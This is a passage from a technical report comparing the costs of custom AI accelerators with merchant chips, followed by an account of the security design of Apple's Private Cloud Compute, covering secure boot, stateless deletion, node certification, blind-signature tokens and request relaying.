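The last source of efficiency is scheduling across the whole fleet. Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decoding mostly needs memory bandwidth, so an operator can give each its own pool of machines and size the pools separately, which is called disaggregated serving. Google can also use optical switches to route around a failed Ironwood chip in seconds. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* describes automatic monitoring that identifies machines slowing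 down a job. Microsoft plans to use Maia 200 to generate training data as well as answer users, and generating data could fill quiet hours.

### The measured gains and their baselines

Most of the published figures come from the companies that designed the chips, and they use different baselines.

| Chip | Compared with | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | Intel Haswell CPU and NVIDIA K80 GPU | 15 to 30 times as fast; 30 to 80 times the operations per watt | Google's measurements, in Jouppi and colleagues |
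| TPU 8i | Ironwood | 80% more performance per dollar | Google's claim, on Google Cloud's product page |
| TPU 8t and 8i | Ironwood | Twice the performance per watt | Google's claim, reported by ITPro |
| Maia 200 | "Latest generation hardware in our fleet" | 30% more performance per dollar | Microsoft's claim |
| Maia 300 | "Leading GPU-based systems" | 40% more tokens per megawatt | Microsoft's estimate, reported by Deutscher |
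| Ironwood | NVIDIA B200 and B300 | 19% and 34% lower cost per token at 100 tokens per second per user | SemiAnalysis's tests and cost estimates, in Ibarra and colleagues |

A new custom chip is unlikely to achieve gains like those in the first row today. The K80 was a general-purpose GPU with no matrix units. NVIDIA has since added them, along with low-precision formats, so a new custom chip competes with merchant chips built for AI. Jouppi and colleagues also could not publish what Google paid for its hardware, so they used power as a rough substitute for cost.

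The 80 per cent figure for the TPU 8i applies only to large mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token) when they have to respond quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* includes both conditions, but Vahdat's announcement gives the number without them. The figure compares the TPU 8i with Google's previous chip, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between a TPU and a GPU.

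Microsoft's baselines are vaguer. It does not name the hardware that Maia 200 beats by 30 per cent. SiliconANGLE (2026) took it to be the original Maia chip, which would make the claim much weaker than if it were a new NVIDIA GPU. Deutscher takes the "GPU-based systems" in the Maia 300 estimate to be NVIDIA's, and InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned the efficiency claim. Any per-dollar figure also depends on how each chip is priced. If a company values its own chip at cost and a GPU at its market price, part of the apparent efficiency advantage comes from avoiding NVIDIA's margin. That is the right comparison for a purchasing decision, but it is poor evidence that the custom chip is better engineered.

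SemiAnalysis ran the main outside comparison in September 2026. The test used the open-weight model Qwen3.5 397B in 8-bit format, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Ironwood did best at 20 tokens per second per user, where it produced 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200. Each Ironwood chip was only about 5 per cent faster, so nearly all the advantage came from its lower hourly cost, which SemiAnalysis estimated with its own cost model. Users also waited longer for an answer to begin on Ironwood, 5.4 seconds on average against 3.8 on the B200.

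The same test gives a rough value for owning the design. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of Google's internal cost, $1.03 per chip-hour, the chip's advantage over the B200 rises from 50 to 77 per cent. That implies an outside buyer's cost of about $1.21, so Google's cost is roughly 15 per cent lower.

These tests are independent of Google's marketing, but Google's engineers were involved, spending hundreds of hours with partner companies to prepare the software. Ironwood also lost some comparisons. NVIDIA's chips were still cheaper in 4-bit format, and its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, had an advantage of about 30 per cent at medium response times when it used disaggregated serving and Ironwood did not.

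Two months later, some of the ranking had changed. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) tested the chips on long tasks in which AI agents take many turns. With disaggregated serving, Ironwood now beat the GB300 on Qwen3.5 at every speed in 8-bit format and matched its 4-bit results. On GLM-5.2, it delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as NVIDIA's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X in 8-bit format, although NVIDIA's 4-bit version was cheaper still but lost some accuracy. On Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed with GPUs in mind, Ironwood was only competitive.

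Customers who rent chips see smaller differences. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) compared Google's list prices for running a Google model on TPUs and GPUs. An hour of serving cost $21.52 on eight Trillium TPUs and $22.12 on a GPU server. With long prompts, the TPUs were 41 per cent cheaper per output token. Further training of the model cost $56 on TPUs and $119 on GPUs. The paper states that GPUs cost 1.82 times as much as TPUs for one training run and a day of serving, but its table gives that ratio for a single hour of serving, and the ratio for a day is about 1.14.

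In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven types of accelerator, including an older TPU, and found that the best choice changed with the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests in a batch. A company should therefore test candidate chips on its own workload, with security features switched on, because confidential computing reduces throughput somewhat.

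### A break-even calculation

As an illustration, suppose a custom chip programme costs $1 billion and a merchant chip costs $35,000. Each custom chip costs $12,000 to make and does 0.6 times the work of a merchant chip, so replacing one merchant chip costs $12,000 / 0.6 = $20,000 and saves the company $15,000.

Let F be the programme's fixed cost, Pₘ and P꜀ the prices of the merchant and custom chips, and r the share of a merchant chip's work that one custom chip does. The break-even volume, in merchant-chip equivalents, is

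N = F / (Pₘ − P꜀ / r)

Here N is $1 billion / $15,000, or about 67,000 equivalents. Each equivalent takes 1 / 0.6 custom chips, so the company has to install about 111,000 of them.

These assumptions favour the custom chip, giving it 1.75 times the work per dollar. That is about the same as SemiAnalysis's estimate for Ironwood at its best point, and Ironwood comes from Google, which has been making TPUs for more than a decade. The $1 billion programme cost is harder to check because companies rarely publish such figures. The proposal for hardwired chips estimates one-off engineering costs of $184 million, but nobody has built that design, and a company would also have to pay for servers, testing and software.

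If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, including cooling, and the chips run for four years, or about 35,000 hours, a kilowatt of constant load costs about $3,500. Suppose the merchant chip draws 1.2 kilowatts and the custom chip 0.6. Enough custom chips to match one merchant chip would then draw 1.0 kilowatt and save about $700. If the custom chip drew 0.9 kilowatts instead, the same work would take 1.5 kilowatts and add about $1,050 to the bill. Either way, electricity changes the result only slightly. Power matters much more to a company that cannot get a larger grid connection, because a more efficient chip lets it serve more users.

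Software staff make a bigger difference. If 300 engineers maintain the compiler and adapt new models to the chip, and each costs $500,000 per year, they add $600 million over the four years and raise the fixed cost to $1.6 billion.

| Case | Saving per equivalent | Break-even, merchant-chip equivalents | Break-even, custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and chips only | $15,000 | 67,000 | 111,000 |
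| With electricity | $15,700 | 64,000 | 106,000 |
| With electricity and software staff | $15,700 | 102,000 | 170,000 |
| All costs; merchant price falls to $25,000 | $5,700 | 281,000 | 468,000 |
| All costs; merchant chip does 50% more work at the same price and power | $3,900 | 405,000 | 1,013,000 |

The largest companies can reach these volumes, but few others need 170,000 accelerators. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) reports that Microsoft may install more than a million Maia 300 chips next year, and Ibarra and colleagues put Anthropic's commitments at over a million Google TPUs.

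Apple's fixed cost is much smaller because it starts from chips it already makes. If adapting one for servers cost $100 million, the figure in the first row of the table would fall to about 6,700 equivalents. The actual figure could be higher, because a processor designed for laptops may do a much smaller share of a GPU's work.

### How utilisation changes the cost

The calculation so far treats all installed capacity as useful. A server costs nearly as much when it is idle as when it is busy, because most of the expense is the purchase price. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) builds an hourly cost from the purchase price, the years of use, the utilisation, the electricity and the maintenance. In a simplified form,

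cost per answer ≈ C / (u × q)

where C is the fixed cost per hour, q is the number of answers the server could give in an hour at full load, and u is its utilisation, the share of that capacity doing useful work.

A $35,000 chip that lasts four years costs about $1 per hour. If it could give 1,000 answers an hour, each answer would cost about 0.17 cents at 60 per cent utilisation. At 10 per cent, the level that former employees reportedly gave for PCC, each would cost 1 cent, or six times as much. The real ratio is a little lower because a busy chip uses more electricity. Even so, of the efficiency gains in the tables above, only those of the first TPU would make up for the difference.

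Utilisation matters most when the alternative is renting. At the break-even point with all costs except the building and network included, custom capacity equal to one merchant chip costs about $1.12 per hour, whether or not anyone uses it. If the company could rent the same capacity for $2.50 per hour and pay only for the hours it needed, owning would be cheaper only above 45 per cent utilisation. Including the building and network would raise that threshold.

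High utilisation can slow responses. Ironwood produced the most tokens per dollar with 256 requests in progress at once, but users then waited more than five seconds for an answer to begin. A service that has to respond quickly at its busiest hour will have spare machines at night. Custom chips can be harder to keep busy because they run fewer kinds of software. Some also draw more power when idle; Golden and colleagues measured 10 to 60 per cent more on accelerators from Cerebras, SambaNova and Intel's Gaudi line than on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs.

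### Whether merchant chips catch up

The usual objection to a custom chip is that merchant chips improve quickly, and the break-even volume in this example depends heavily on how much they improve. If the merchant chip does 50 per cent more work for the same price and power, break-even rises from 170,000 custom chips to about a million. Google claims an 80 per cent gain for its own latest inference chip. If NVIDIA's chip improved by that much at the same price, the custom chip would do only a third of its work. The same work would then cost $36,000 on custom chips and $35,000 on merchant ones, so the programme could not recover its cost at any volume. Custom chips already in service would still be cheap to run, but there would be no reason to make more. A custom chip that arrived late would also have less time to earn back its cost.

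The company therefore has to keep designing new chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that Google has gone from one processor every two years to two in one year, and expects the pace to increase. Successive designs share some of the engineering, but each chip has to be sold or used enough to cover the cost of its own share before the next one replaces it.

The objection also concerns software. Ibarra and colleagues note that development of vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving models, concentrates on NVIDIA chips when a new model comes out. On TPUs, a model whose dimensions fit the matrix unit takes weeks of tuning, and one that doesn't fit needs new low-level code before its performance is competitive. Google was still building native PyTorch support for outside customers in September 2026. A company that runs only a few models of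 its own avoids much of this work, but it cannot adopt a rival's new model as quickly.

Large buyers reply that the programme also gives them bargaining power. A company that buys 500,000 merchant chips at $35,000 each spends $17.5 billion, so a discount of just over 9 per cent would cover the entire $1.6 billion. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) says that the Maia programme could reduce Microsoft's reliance on NVIDIA, but does not report a discount. There is better evidence that NVIDIA responds to competition. Shan and colleagues report that after Google published its first agent results, NVIDIA had engineers and AI agents working nights and weekends to improve its own. Ironwood still did 1.64 times as much work per dollar as NVIDIA's first new 4-bit entry across most of the range. But any improvement in NVIDIA's software helps all its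 customers, including those that never designed a chip.

This benefit is easy to count twice, because a discount on merchant chips also reduces what each custom chip saves. If the threat of a custom chip brought the merchant price down to $25,000, the company would need 468,000 custom chips to break even instead of 170,000. Continuing might still be right, since the discount on the merchant chips it still buys could outweigh any loss on the custom chip, but that would depend on how many it buys.

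Google's decision to sell TPUs means that a new custom chip has to beat the TPU as well as the GPU. If a TPU did 50 per cent more work per dollar than the merchant chip in the example, the same work would cost about $23,300. Assuming similar power use, a company would then need to replace the equivalent of nearly 400,000 merchant chips to justify its own design. Below that volume, it could buy TPUs and keep its software compatible with GPUs, which would give it some bargaining power without a chip programme.

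## Building a server that keeps no user data

Apple built its own AI servers mainly for privacy rather than to save money. In 2024 it turned its promise to users into five engineering requirements, and it kept all five when it extended Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to Google's cloud in 2026. Apple's technical manual for the system, the Private Cloud Compute Security Guide, begins with these requirements. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies, saved a copy of the guide in August 2026.

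| Requirement | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits keep the promise, and Apple can restrict and analyse every part it depends on |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's own engineers have no way round those limits on a running server, even in an emergency |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one user's requests without attacking the whole system |
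| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run it |

Stateless computation rules out keeping user data in a chat history, logs or debugging records. Apple's staff must also have no access to the data, even while the node is processing it.

Mortensen explains enforceable guarantees with the example of remote access. If a company only forbids its administrators to open a shell on a server, someone can still do so by ignoring the rule or stealing a password. Removing the shell prevents both. An outside authority can also override a company's rules. A court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted, and the duty to keep new logs lasted until September 2025. A court could not obtain old requests from a server that had never been able to keep them, although it might try to make the company change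 the software.

Non-targetability and verifiable transparency depend mostly on how Apple routes requests and publishes its software. The node itself has to satisfy the other three requirements.

### Starting the node

A PCC node starts in stages, and each stage limits what can run in the next. The process depends on the Secure Enclave, the security processor that shares a chip with the CPU and GPU. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) describes it as a physically separate processor with its own small operating system, sepOS. The Secure Enclave encrypts its data in main memory and stores a code with each block to detect tampering. Other circuits monitor the chip's voltage and clock speed, because an attacker who disturbs either at the right moment can make a processor skip a security check.

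This separation should protect the Secure Enclave's secrets even if an attacker takes over the CPU. On a PCC node, those secrets include the private keys that decrypt users' requests. Apple says nobody can duplicate or extract these keys. The 2021 survey noted that Apple had published few details of the design. For PCC, Apple promised to release sepOS in readable form, which it had not done for any other platform. Researchers can now study the software, but not the circuits.

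**Secure boot** begins when the power comes on. The chip runs a small program that Apple fixed into the silicon during manufacture and that no update can change. This program checks Apple's signature on the next one, a bootloader called iBoot, before starting it. iBoot then checks the core of the operating system in the same way. Each check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the program. Apple signs the hash H(P) of a program P with its private key to produce a signature s. The node runs P only if

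Verify(K, H(P), s) = true

where K is Apple's public key. To start altered software, an attacker would need Apple's private key or a flaw in one of the checks. A flaw in the first program would be the most serious, because Apple could not repair it on chips already in service.

Apple protects the stored operating system and the model's weights with the Signed System Volume, a method it already used on the Mac. It hashes every piece of data, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until a single value represents the whole volume. Changing one weight would change that value, so a compromised program could not hide part of a user's request in the stored model.

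**Code signing** then controls which programs may run. An ordinary signature check accepts any program with a valid signature, but a PCC node accepts only those on a fixed list called a trust cache. Apple signs the list and approves it for a specific node, and the Secure Enclave loads it so that no one can change it while the node is running. Apple's own debugging tools may well have valid signatures, but the node cannot run them unless they are on its list.

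A list of programs cannot include instructions that nobody has written yet, so PCC nodes block **just-in-time compilation**, in which a program writes new machine instructions into memory and then runs them. Web browsers use this technique to speed up pages. With it blocked, an attacker who found a flaw in the inference software could not simply send new instructions inside a prompt and have the processor run them.

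The attacker could still try to make a program run its existing instructions in a harmful order by altering the stored addresses that determine which instruction runs next. Apple's processors attach a short cryptographic code, called a Pointer Authentication Code, to such addresses and check it before using them. Sandboxing also restricts which files and services each program can reach.

The **operating system** is a cut-down version of iOS with added software for managing the fleet and running models. Apple wrote the parts that control and distribute inference work in Swift, a programming language designed to stop programs from reading or writing outside their own memory. On a shared AI server, such an error could put one user's text into another user's answer. The software that first handles an incoming request also has its own memory area, because an attacker can reach it most directly.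 The 2026 Guide describes a similar separation for pictures and video. Decoding compressed files is a frequent source of security flaws, so it runs in a separate program from the ones that use the results.

The last stage before user data arrives is Restricted Execution Mode. According to the description of PCC that Apple attached to EY's 2026 audit report, only programs with a specific policy for this mode can run from then on, which blocks debugging and administrative commands. Apple can presumably therefore set up the machine with tools that stop working before the first request.

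In case these barriers have flaws, Apple offers researchers up to $100,000 for running unattested code on a node, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that can run any code with any permissions.

### Deleting a request step by step

When a user asks for a summary of an email, the node decrypts the email, and the text and the key-value cache build up in memory while the model runs. PCC can spread a request over several nodes, each of which then has data to delete. PCC deletes this data at three different times.

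1. **After the reply**, the inference program deletes the data associated with the request.
2. **Periodically**, the node recycles the address spaces that handle user data. An address space is the memory available to one program, and replacing it clears anything the program failed to delete.
3. **At each restart**, the Secure Enclave creates a new random encryption key for the data volume, the part of the storage that programs can write to. It does not save the old key, so anything written before the restart becomes unreadable.

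Only the change of key at restart is cryptographic. The drive holds files only in encrypted form, and after a restart the node has a new, unrelated key that cannot decrypt them. If the keys are 256 bits long, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values for the old key, far too many to try. Because no program has to finish cleaning up first, this also works if the power fails or somebody removes the drive. Apple calls this arrangement Ephemeral Data Mode, according to EY's report.

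The promise that nothing remains after the reply depends on software correctly deleting the request and recycling the memory. A node can read its own drive until it restarts, so if a program wrongly wrote the email there, the encryption would make the copy unreadable only after a restart. Consistent with this, Apple calls the erasure of the data volume an "enforceable guarantee" but simply states that the inference process deletes each request. Even the cryptographic erasure depends on the Secure Enclave choosing unpredictable keys and keeping no copies.

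Recycling memory can greatly reduce the damage from a software mistake. If a node handled 10,000 requests an hour and a bug left one in every thousand in memory, an intruder would find 7,200 requests after 30 days without recycling. If the node recycled its memory every hour, the intruder would find at most ten. These figures are illustrative, since Apple's announcement does not say how often nodes recycle their memory.

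Newer features make "stateless" a less exact description. The Guide's contents page lists a Multi-Turn Agent that handles conversations over a lasting connection, with "bounded cross-request state".

In these conversations, some information from one message is still available when the next arrives, so users need to know when the whole exchange disappears as well as what happens after each reply.

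Training would be a bigger problem, because it can leave traces of the data in the weights that remain after the original text is deleted. Trail of Bits, a security company, asked in its analysis *PCC* (2024) whether Apple would ever use PCC to train models. Apple has committed to using each request only to answer it, which rules out training, and a stateless server would be poorly suited to training anyway. Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests, but their test would not have detected a stored copy that never influenced an answer.

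### Replacing the administrator's tools

Apple built PCC nodes without a remote shell, an interactive debugger or a general-purpose logging system. It also left out Developer Mode, which allows extra debugging on its other devices. Code signing would stop an administrator from loading new programs through a shell, but Apple judged that such open-ended access would still give attackers too many opportunities.

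Engineers still need to know whether the servers are working, so PCC nodes can send out logs and metrics. They can send only those that Apple has specified in advance and reviewed. Such a record might contain an error code, the number of tokens and the response time, with no field for the prompt. Apple has published the source code of splunkloggingd, the program that filters these logs.

The filter is also software and can fail. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes a PCC flaw that could have let an attacker with privileged network access leak sensitive information. Apple has fixed it. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, a researcher used the flaw in a test environment to redirect logs containing details such as the number of tokens in a request, which indicates how long an email is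 but not what it says.

Apple can still manage a running node in some ways. The 2026 Guide describes settings that Apple can change between restarts, and "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities". These tools make the fleet easier to run, but they also give researchers more to check, since a setting that looks harmless could affect what leaves the node.

### Working through an outage

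Suppose a new release contains a bug that crashes the inference program on one request in 100,000. If the service receives 1,000 requests a second, it will have a crash about every 100 seconds.

On a conventional service, an engineer could open a shell on an affected server, read the log and attach a debugger. If the log included prompts, the team would have 20 failing examples after about half an hour. The engineer might notice that they all contained the same unusual table, and could then test a fix on one server.

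On PCC, the engineer could see that crashes had increased, and perhaps that they affected long requests, if Apple had already approved metrics for both. The engineer could not see the prompts. Restarting a node might restore service, but it would also make everything on its data volume unreadable, including any evidence not already exported in an approved log.

The team would have to reproduce the crash with its own test data. Finding 20 examples would take about two million test requests, assuming they resembled real ones. At one request a second each, 100 test nodes would need about five and a half hours. If the bug appeared only with a kind of table missing from the test data, the team might never find it. The team could do some of this work in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which runs the PCC software in a virtual machine on a Mac, where engineers and outside researchers can modify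 and debug it.

Once the team had found the bug, it would not be able to patch a live node by hand. It would have to build and sign a new release and add it to the public log before users' devices would accept it. A new metric would need the same process and a privacy review. The quickest way to restore service would probably be to roll back to the previous release and look for the cause afterwards.

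Statelessness makes it easier for engineers to take a PCC node out of service during an outage. The node has no user data worth backing up, so other nodes can take over its work. This requires spare nodes, which lower utilisation and raise the cost of each answer.

If a user complains about a bad email summary, Apple also cannot look up the original email and has to ask the user for it. Mortensen also points out that anonymous requests make billing difficult. A company that gives each customer 2,000 tokens has to count that customer's use, which conflicts with hiding who sent each request. Apple avoids this problem because it does not charge PCC users by the token, but a company selling a similar service would have to deal with it.

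### What another builder can copy

Much of the design does not require a custom chip.

| Part of Apple's node | Possible substitute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Enclave | A standard security chip, or the protected area of a merchant CPU | The GPU needs protection too |
| Fixed list of programs | A signed Linux image with a list of permitted programs | The builder has to assemble and maintain it |
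| No new code at runtime | Compiling all code before release | Many AI tools generate code while running |
| New storage key at each restart | An encrypted drive with a temporary random key | The key must never leave protected memory |
| Deletion and memory recycling | The same methods | Restarting programs takes time |
| Approved metrics instead of a shell | The same methods | Faults take longer to diagnose |

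Mortensen suggests protecting keys with the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip widely available on Intel and AMD computers. Cloud companies also offer virtual versions, but these may not give the same protection as a physical chip. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how software inside a protected area of a processor can encrypt everything it writes to disk with keys that exist only in that area's memory, which has a similar result to Apple's disposable storage key. The paper also warns that untrusted code in the protected area could copy a user's data out of it, so secure hardware still requires careful deletion and logging.

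*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that combines many of these pieces, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Apple also reused several of its software methods on Google's servers, so those methods do not depend on owning the chip. They include a separate process for reading incoming requests and frequent recycling of the inference software.

Owning the chip and operating system gives Apple control over details that a buyer has to accept as they are. Apple decides what the Secure Enclave does, how the chip starts and which parts of iOS remain. Because it uses a single chip, Apple also doesn't have to protect data passing between a separate CPU and GPU, as servers with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs do. A smaller company could reproduce the behaviour of Apple's operating system, but would struggle to match the security work that Apple has already paid for through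 the iPhone.

The disadvantage is that users have to trust one company, Apple, to design the chip, sign the software and operate the service. *OpenPcc* presents its use of merchant hardware as an improvement because the evidence about a server comes from parties other than its operator. That helps users who worry about a dishonest operator, but it also adds companies whose mistakes could expose their data.

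The company with 200 servers for law firms could start by removing the shell, using a temporary storage key, recycling memory and limiting what the logs can contain, none of which needs a special chip. Before launch, it should break a test server and ask its engineers to find the fault using only the approved metrics. If they need another measurement, adding it at that stage will be much easier than during a real outage.

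## Admitting servers to the fleet and routing requests to them

The protections inside a PCC node help a user only if the phone sends the email to a genuine node. An attacker might build a counterfeit server, alter a real one on its way to the data centre, or break into a few servers and steer one person's requests to them. Apple assumes that some attackers can physically reach a node, defeat part of its hardware security and read the data it is processing. It aims to make an attack on many servers very expensive and likely to be discovered, and to ensure that an attack on a few cannot target a chosen user, though it doesn't claim to stop every physical attack.

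### How a server earns its certificate

At the factory, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams examine it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process, and only a server that passes receives a certificate.

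The certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular PCC node. The key is rooted in the UID, a secret number unique to each Secure Enclave. Recent Macs have a Secure Enclave too, but an iPhone will not send a PCC request to a machine without a valid certificate, so an attacker can't simply pass off a Mac as a node.

Ernst & Young's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) includes Apple's own description of how it issues these certificates. The certificate authority, the system that signs them, stays offline. Apple presents signing requests to it in a formal procedure called a ceremony. The checks before signing require several parties, so no one person can admit a server.

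One ceremony may cover thousands of nodes, and each node has to pass five checks. A ceremony for 5,000 nodes produces 25,000 results, too many for people to examine consistently by hand, so Apple wrote a software toolkit to do it. Every ceremony starts by confirming that the toolkit is an approved version. The toolkit compares the software each node reports running with the approved values in the **transparency log**, the public record of PCC software releases. It can also run one check on one node and print the whole exchange, so that an auditor can repeat the check without the toolkit.

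The table sets out what each step prevents. The signs in the last column are inferences from how the steps work.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Sign of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging at manufacture | Somebody adds or swaps a component after the server leaves the factory | The server no longer matches its images |
| Seal and tamper switch | Somebody opens the case in transit | A broken seal or a tripped switch |
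| Revalidation on arrival | An altered or substituted server joins the fleet | Records from independent sources disagree |
| Multi-party signing ceremony | One dishonest employee certifies a bad server | A failed check, or a certificate that matches no ceremony |
| Outside observer | Apple's teams skip a step or collude | The observer's account differs from Apple's |

An image of a circuit board will not show a change inside a chip. The certificate also describes the server only as it was on the day of the ceremony, so an attacker who reached the server a year later might be able to tamper with it without invalidating the certificate.

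The certificates also depend on Apple creating the nodes' keys properly. Mortensen gives the hypothetical examples of Apple generating the keys carelessly or giving every node the same key. In either case, a valid certificate would prove very little. A phone could not detect either mistake, so users depend on the people who watch and audit the process.

### Proving eligibility without giving a name

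Apple doesn't charge for PCC, but every request costs it money, so it has to turn away outsiders and limit heavy use. Most services do this with an account login. In PCC, a login would attach a name to each request, and anyone who controlled the routing could then pick out one person's traffic. Apple's protocol therefore separates checking the user from handling the request. Dittmar and colleagues describe it in seven steps.

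1. The user's device identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service, which takes no part in processing requests.
2. If the device may use PCC, the Identity Service issues a Token Granting Token (TGT). This is a long-lived proof of eligibility for one user on one device.
3. The device shows the TGT to a separate Token Granting Service, which it contacts through the relay, and asks for single-use tokens.
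4. The Token Granting Service checks the TGT and returns a batch of One-Time Tokens (OTTs).
5. When the user asks for an email summary, the device encrypts the request and the TGT together for the node. It attaches one OTT outside the encrypted part and sends everything through the relay.
6. Apple's gateway checks the OTT and passes the request on.
7. The node decrypts the request, checks the TGT and produces the summary.

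The device repeats the first four steps only when it runs out of OTTs or its TGT stops being valid. Fetching tokens in batches also helps protect privacy. If a device fetched one token just before each request, an attacker could match the two events by their timing.

Using OTTs alone would be simpler but would make it hard to limit use. According to the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2026), a draft internet standard, the server can tell that each visitor met the requirements for receiving a token, but not whether the same client keeps returning. PCC solves this with the TGT. The Token Granting Service can detect that a TGT has already been used to collect several batches of OTTs, and can refuse to issue more or block the TGT, without learning whose it is.

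The TGT travels inside the encrypted request because it stays the same from one request to the next, so a gateway that could read it could group all of a device's requests. Only the node that processes the request can read it, and Apple says it currently uses it there only as a check. Apple included the TGT so that it could act against abuse later, for example if somebody used PCC to attack the nodes.

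This choice weakens privacy because a node that received two requests from the same device could link them by their shared TGT, although the TGT would not reveal the user's name. Sending requests to different nodes makes this less likely.

The tokens mainly prevent unauthorised and excessive use. A rejected token, a TGT that requests too many batches, or an OTT that appears twice would each be a sign of trouble. To detect reuse, the gateway has to remember each used OTT until it expires. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's check was less strict than the name "one-time token" suggests.

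### How a blind signature works

The Identity Service signs each TGT and can identify who received it. With ordinary signatures, it could keep a copy of the signature and recognise it later. Apple prevents this by using blind signatures for both TGTs and OTTs.

Mortensen compares the system to an arcade, where a customer buys coins at the counter and spends them at the machines. The machines can check that a coin is valid, but not who bought it. Coins keep the buyer anonymous because they all look alike, but each digital token has to be different to prevent copying, so the issuer has to sign it without seeing it. This is like signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The user seals a numbered slip inside, and the issuer signs the outside, which copies the signature onto the slip. The user then discards the envelope and keeps a signed slip whose number the issuer never saw.

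*RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies how to do this with RSA, a long-established public-key system. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All calculations are "mod n", meaning that only the remainder after dividing by n is kept. The issuer chooses the numbers so that raising a value to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original value.

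Let m be the token in numerical form. The device picks a random number r, the equivalent of the envelope, and sends the issuer

z = m · rᵉ mod n

The issuer signs this by raising it to its secret power:

zᵈ = (m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r mod n

The device knows r, so it can divide it out. This leaves an ordinary signature on m:

s = mᵈ mod n

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that sᵉ = m mod n.

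A toy example uses n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. Suppose the token is m = 5 and the device picks r = 2. It sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 mod 33. The issuer calculates 7⁷ mod 33 and returns 28. The device divides by 2 and gets the signature 14. To check it, the gateway calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

The issuer handles only 7 and 28, while the gateway receives 5 and 14. The issuer cannot work out the token from 7, because a token of 2 with a random number of 26 would also have produced 7. Real values of n have hundreds of digits, and the full standard also hashes and pads the token before signing it.

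The scheme also helps enforce rate limits. Denis and colleagues cite a proof, which relies on a standard kind of assumption about RSA, that a client cannot turn n signatures into n + 1 valid tokens, so a device that received 100 OTTs cannot make a 101st. The gateway needs only the public numbers to check a token, so an attacker who broke into the gateway could not use it to create new tokens.

Blinding still depends on the issuer using the same key for everyone. If the issuer signed one person's tokens with a different key, that key would identify them even if the device had hidden m. Users could notice this only by comparing the keys they received. Denis and colleagues also warn that a dishonest issuer could use a malformed key to learn about tokens that are easy to guess. The versions they recommend avoid this by adding 32 random bytes to each token.

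### Hiding the network address

PCC needs the relay because an anonymous token would achieve little if the request arrived from the user's home IP address. Mortensen identifies the relay's operator as Cloudflare. The relay uses the Oblivious HTTP protocol, which Cloudflare's *Privacy Gateway* describes in general terms. The device encrypts each request with the receiving server's public key, and the relay forwards it over a separate connection.

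Using a new connection hides the device's fingerprint as well as its address. Devices differ slightly in how they set up secure connections, and a server can use those differences as a fingerprint. Cloudflare lists this fingerprint among the details that Oblivious HTTP conceals, and adds that the server should not be able to link a request to later ones from the same client.

In PCC, the gateway removes only an outer layer of encryption. Underneath are the OTT, some routing information and a request that only the selected nodes can decrypt. Mortensen counts roughly six layers of encryption before the request reaches the node. These layers add some work for the device and the servers, but Mortensen gives no measurements of the delay.

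The relay prevents an attacker inside Apple's data centre from steering traffic by IP address. Apple says an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to do that. A failure at this step would be harder to notice than at any other. If the relay changed a request, decryption would fail and the service would return an error. But if the relay operator secretly gave Apple its records of who connected and when, every request would still work normally. Only an investigation of either company or a disclosure by an employee would reveal the sharing.

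### Checking the node before sending the key

Before sending any of the user's data, the device chooses which nodes may read the request. It contacts the load balancer through the relay and receives a list of nodes that are likely to be free. It checks each node's certificate and attestation. The attestation identifies the node's software by its measurements, which are hashes of the code, and the device looks for these hashes in the transparency log.

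Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write this kind of rule as a formula. For a server workload B with measurement m(B) and a log L, the device accepts B if

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∈ means "is in", so the attestation has to be genuine and the software has to be on the list.

The device encrypts the request with a new key, then encrypts that key separately for each node that passed the check, which Apple calls wrapping the key. This way, the device doesn't have to encrypt and send the whole request again for every node. A node that failed the check receives no wrapped key, so it could not read the request even if it received it by mistake.

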